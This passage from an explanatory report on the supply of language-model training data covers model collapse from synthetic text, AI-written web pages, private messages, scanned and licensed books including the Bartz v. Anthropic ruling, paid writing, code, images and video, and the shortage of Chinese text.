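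Dohmatob's team also trained a 124-million-parameter language model on children's stories. Even moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed its improvement as the training set grew. The team expected progress to stop eventually, but the runs did not reach that point.

### What counts as collapse, and what checking repairs

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the term in several incompatible ways. For Shumailov's team, collapse begins when rare content disappears. In Gerstgrasser's theory it means error that grows without limit, and in Dohmatob's it means that more data stops helping. The interpretation of one of Gerstgrasser's experiments depends on which definition is used. The team trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces. Error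 rose only slowly, so accumulation largely worked if collapse means runaway error. But the later pictures no longer showed details such as glasses, which Shumailov's definition counts as early collapse.

Total collapse is a remote prospect, though rare content can disappear far sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in the simplest model of repeated sampling, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the dataset's size, and modern training sets contain trillions of tokens.

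The type of synthetic text also matters. Kang's team found no sign of collapse when training on rewrites, but training on textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with two-thirds textbook-style text also did worse than web text, while a mixture with one-third eventually did better. A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers in its source. A model that writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords has no such source and tends to produce whatever is most typical. The experiment covered only one generation, so it can't show whether rewrites remain safe after ten.

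Checking machine-written text before training on it can keep errors from building up. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows that selecting the good outputs and training only on those can prevent collapse. This is easiest where a test is quick and exact. SYNTH's developers made arithmetic problems by putting new numbers into about 3,000 templates, and had a program recompute each answer. No comparable program can check an essay on medieval trade. Checking also helps more with false content than with missing content, because a filter can't restore a fact that none of the outputs contains.

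Average loss is a poor indicator of missing content because common words and topics dominate the average. Better signs are repeated phrasing, a shrinking vocabulary, and falling accuracy on facts that appear in only a few documents. As *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues, less common languages and dialects are especially vulnerable because they already make up a small part of the data. A developer who tests only in English could miss their decline.

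### Machine-written text on the web

Developers also take in synthetic text unintentionally. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of its false-alarm rate. In 2026 it flagged about 9% of .com pages and about 1% of university and US government pages.

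The figure for new pages is less certain than the overall one. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

So far the web resembles Gerstgrasser's accumulating case, since most of the older human writing is still there. Machine-written text has a more immediate effect on the supply of new human text. Epoch expected the web to grow by up to 10% a year, and if a third of the new text is machine-written, human text grows by less than 7%. Roberts and colleagues reduced the amount of machine-written text in their data by using only pages collected before 2023, but a developer who does the same gives up everything people have written since.

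## Adding private text, code, images and video

A great deal of human writing never reached the public web. Some of it is in private messages and posts, and developers can also scan printed books and transcribe speech. This text adds directly to the supply, apart from differences in quality. Images and video can help with prose only through transfer, which means that learning from one kind of data improves the prediction of another. Code is also text, but it too helps with ordinary prose only through transfer.

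### Private posts and messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens in total, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. For the platforms, they estimated how much people had written on each of four sites and divided it by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook, with 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, gave a total of about 3,000 trillion, while Reddit gave only 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four results was 760 trillion, which they expected to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

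The estimate for messages is based on the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020. At 4.5 tokens each, that comes to 165 trillion tokens a year. This is probably too low, because the average message had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at 0.8 words per token. Email might add 625 trillion tokens a year, even if only a tenth of it is unique.

Adding private text from platforms and messages to the public web could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, which the authors calculated would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. The yardstick gives a roughly similar delay of 1.3 years if private text triples the supply, or 1.8 years if it adds two quadrillion tokens to the median estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web.

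Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would get this much out of private text. Training on it would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected their text to be used this way, and would probably bring lawsuits. Private text is also likely to be worse than web text, and rival companies own different parts of it.

The platforms are much less useful as a source of text because different companies own them. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, hold about 108 trillion tokens on these estimates. Adding that to the indexed web would delay the shortage by less than three months, even if the posts were as good as web pages. Ownership is less of an obstacle for messages, because the quadrillion tokens come from Meta's apps alone. The main obstacles to using messages are privacy and quality, since a six-word message means little to anyone outside the conversation.

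People's conversations with chatbots are a newer private source. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, and chatbot use has grown since. In China, official figures reported in TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) show a rise from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by mid-2025. But only what users type adds to the supply of human text, because the models' answers are synthetic.

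### Scanned and licensed books

Books raise fewer privacy problems, and at least one leading developer has acquired them by the million. *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order in Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright suit by three authors. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal trouble as possible. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many of them used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan*,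 quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on this in about a year.

The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. Scanning the purchased books was fair use too, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones and did not share them. But the exception did not cover the pirated copies the company kept in its permanent library. According to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article on the trade in used books, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

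The ruling makes buying and scanning books look much safer legally than piracy, though other courts may disagree. TMTPost, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that several AI companies have been buying used books through a data broker called ISBNdb, in orders of 1,000 to a million. TMTPost also reports that publishers including Hachette and Elsevier sued Google in July 2026, alleging that it trained its Gemini models on books they had provided only for narrower uses.

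Anthropic resisted putting its training mixes on the record, so the number of tokens can only be estimated. In a sample in Villalobos and colleagues' appendix, books from the pirate collection Books3 average about 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens at 4.15 characters per token. At that length, seven million books would hold about a trillion tokens before removing duplicates, or 3% of the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic also trained on only a fraction of the print books it scanned.

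Even a complete collection of books would be small next to the web. ISBNdb's catalogue lists more than 111 million books, which at the same average length would contain about 16 trillion tokens. Epoch estimates that the web has roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, and adding the books would delay the shortage by two months.

Anthropic came to value books for their reliable facts, organised arguments and good writing, and judged them the most cost-effective way to build a leading model. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 are free of chatbot text. If Sedova and colleagues' finding about scarce material holds for books, a developer can repeat them more often than the rest of a training set.

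Some publishers do sell training rights. According to the order, another large technology company reached a deal with a major publisher. But TMTPost quotes an executive at the technical publisher Packt as saying that AI companies offer only about $10 a book for a permanent licence, which is too little to be worth accepting. At that price, a trillion tokens would cost about $70 million. Other rights holders are separating training from other uses. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look things up in selected books but doesn't allow training on them. A system in limited testing lets website owners quote a price to the programs that collect their pages.

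### Paid writing and transcribed speech

Commissioning new text is far more expensive than licensing books. In an example from Villalobos and colleagues, ten million people type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year. They would write 70 trillion words, or about 88 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That much text is nearly equal to all the good web text in Epoch's count, but it would delay the shortage by less than nine months. If the wages came to $300 billion, a trillion tokens would cost about $3.4 billion, almost 50 times as much as licensing books at $10 each.

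The example also assumes that people can compose useful prose at typing speed all day, which hardly anyone can do. Paying writers makes more sense for small amounts of a particular kind of text. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could have hired staff writers to produce examples of good writing instead of using books, but at a higher cost.

Online video already contains a large amount of speech. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, which is two to three tokens a second. Ten years of uploads therefore contain at most about 30 trillion tokens of speech, even if someone is talking throughout every video. That is roughly the size of one of the largest disclosed training sets. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. If it has the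 same share of all online video, the upper limit for speech in video across the whole internet is around 450 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the raw text of the indexed web. The usable amount would be much smaller after removing music, silence and idle talk.

### Code in place of prose

Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether code can replace prose when prose is scarce. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, replaced different shares of the web text with Python code, and compared scores on 19 language tasks. They trained five models for each share to reduce the effect of chance. Replacing up to half the text did not lower scores, but beyond that they fell quickly. Scores on two tasks, writing sentences from structured data and reasoning about short passages, jumped as soon as the mix contained any code. The researchers suggest that code teaches models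 to keep track of a situation over a long stretch of text.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" concluded that adding code could double the supply of data, and that repeating the doubled set four times should be as good as having eight times as much unique data. The paper did not test that combination directly, and its other results suggest the estimate is optimistic. Models trained on more code had a higher loss on ordinary web text, so a mixture that is half code provides less effective data than the same amount of prose.

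With only a quarter of the original text, making up the rest with Python lowered scores, while four passes over the text did not noticeably lower them. Code is useful because people want models that can program, but it seems a weaker substitute for prose than a few more passes over the text. It would also take 100 trillion tokens of code to double Epoch's 100 trillion tokens of good text.

### Images and video

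Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its stock of video to 1,350 trillion. An earlier study had estimated that an image contains at least as much information as about three text tokens, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image. The team chose 30 tokens per image, multiplied that by the number of photographs from ten years, and treated each second of video as a separate image. They estimated the amount of video on YouTube, then used the site's share of traffic to scale that up to a worldwide total.

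The paper's video estimate contains an arithmetic error. Ten years of YouTube uploads at 30 tokens a second come to nearly 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Correcting this raises the video total to about 4,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues judged the two stocks too small to prevent a shortage. On the published figures, adding both to the indexed web multiplies the supply by about four and delays the shortage by 1.6 years. The correction raises the multiple to more than nine and the delay to 2.6 years, which is hard to dismiss. People could also record far more. Factories made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce over a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Astronomy and genomics could add about 10^18 tokens, though these data are noisy and highly repetitive.

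All these delays are based on the assumption that 30 tokens of video improve a model's predictions of text as much as 30 tokens of text would. If video doesn't improve those predictions at all, the delay is zero. The authors suspect that most of the useful information in video may be in the spoken words, in which case transcripts would capture most of the benefit with about a tenth as many tokens.

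There is little evidence on how much does transfer from other kinds of data to text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found that several other kinds of data had some synergy with text when a model trained on an even mix of the two. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much text a given amount of image data could replace. To measure this directly, researchers could train one model on a fixed amount of text and another on the same text plus images, then work out how much extra text the first model needs to match the second. The results with Python are a reason for caution, because code is much closer to prose than pictures are, and large amounts of it still did not make up for missing text.

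Video has a clearer use in robotics, where the tasks are physical. Lorica reports that one company trained a robot model on more than a million hours of human video. Another project turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data, partly by inserting robot arms into the picture. Neither result is evidence that video makes a model better at predicting text.

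### The shortage in Chinese

Developers who want to train mainly on Chinese text already face a shortage. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts Chinese at 1.3% of websites in August 2026, compared with 49.5% for English. The website share understates the amount of Chinese text, because a large site counts the same as a small one. Chinese makes up 4.8% of Common Crawl, according to Wang and Zhi's *推动AI高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* (2024).

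Taking 4.8% of Epoch's figures gives about 5 trillion distinct tokens of good Chinese text, or 14 trillion allowing for repetition. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, so a developer who trained only on Chinese text and kept up with the largest training sets would have run out around then.

Official statements suggest that Chinese developers have found more Chinese data than the estimated stock of good public text. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Bureau, said in 2025 that most of the country's models trained on more than 60% Chinese data, according to TechNode. For a training set as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, 60% would be about 20 trillion tokens, four times that stock. Developers could reach that amount by repeating text, translating it, generating it or using private sources. Liu may also have been describing mostly smaller models, for which the public supply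 is enough.

The divided ownership of data that worried Epoch is a practical problem in China. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and that publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work.

In June 2026 the Chinese government issued a plan to build more datasets. It aims to have a range of high-quality industry datasets built and tested in real use by the end of 2028, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). The plan also covers data labelling, common standards and a market in which companies pay for data. It would add little to the supply of general Chinese prose. Its fields include manufacturing, energy, healthcare and autonomous driving, and CSET's *Implementation Plan*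 (2026), a translation of the April draft, places particular emphasis on data for robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

China already had about 120,000 such datasets, totaling 1,565 petabytes, by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). That is about 900 times the size of all the plain text on the indexed web, based on Epoch's figures, so nearly all of it must be something other than prose. Its value for predicting Chinese text therefore also depends on how well training on other kinds of data transfers to text.

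Paid writing could increase the supply of text proportionally more in Chinese than in English, because the existing supply is much smaller. Seven Chinese pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data. If these workers instead wrote prose at the pace in Epoch's example, they would produce roughly 1.2 trillion tokens a year, about a quarter of the estimated stock of good Chinese web text.
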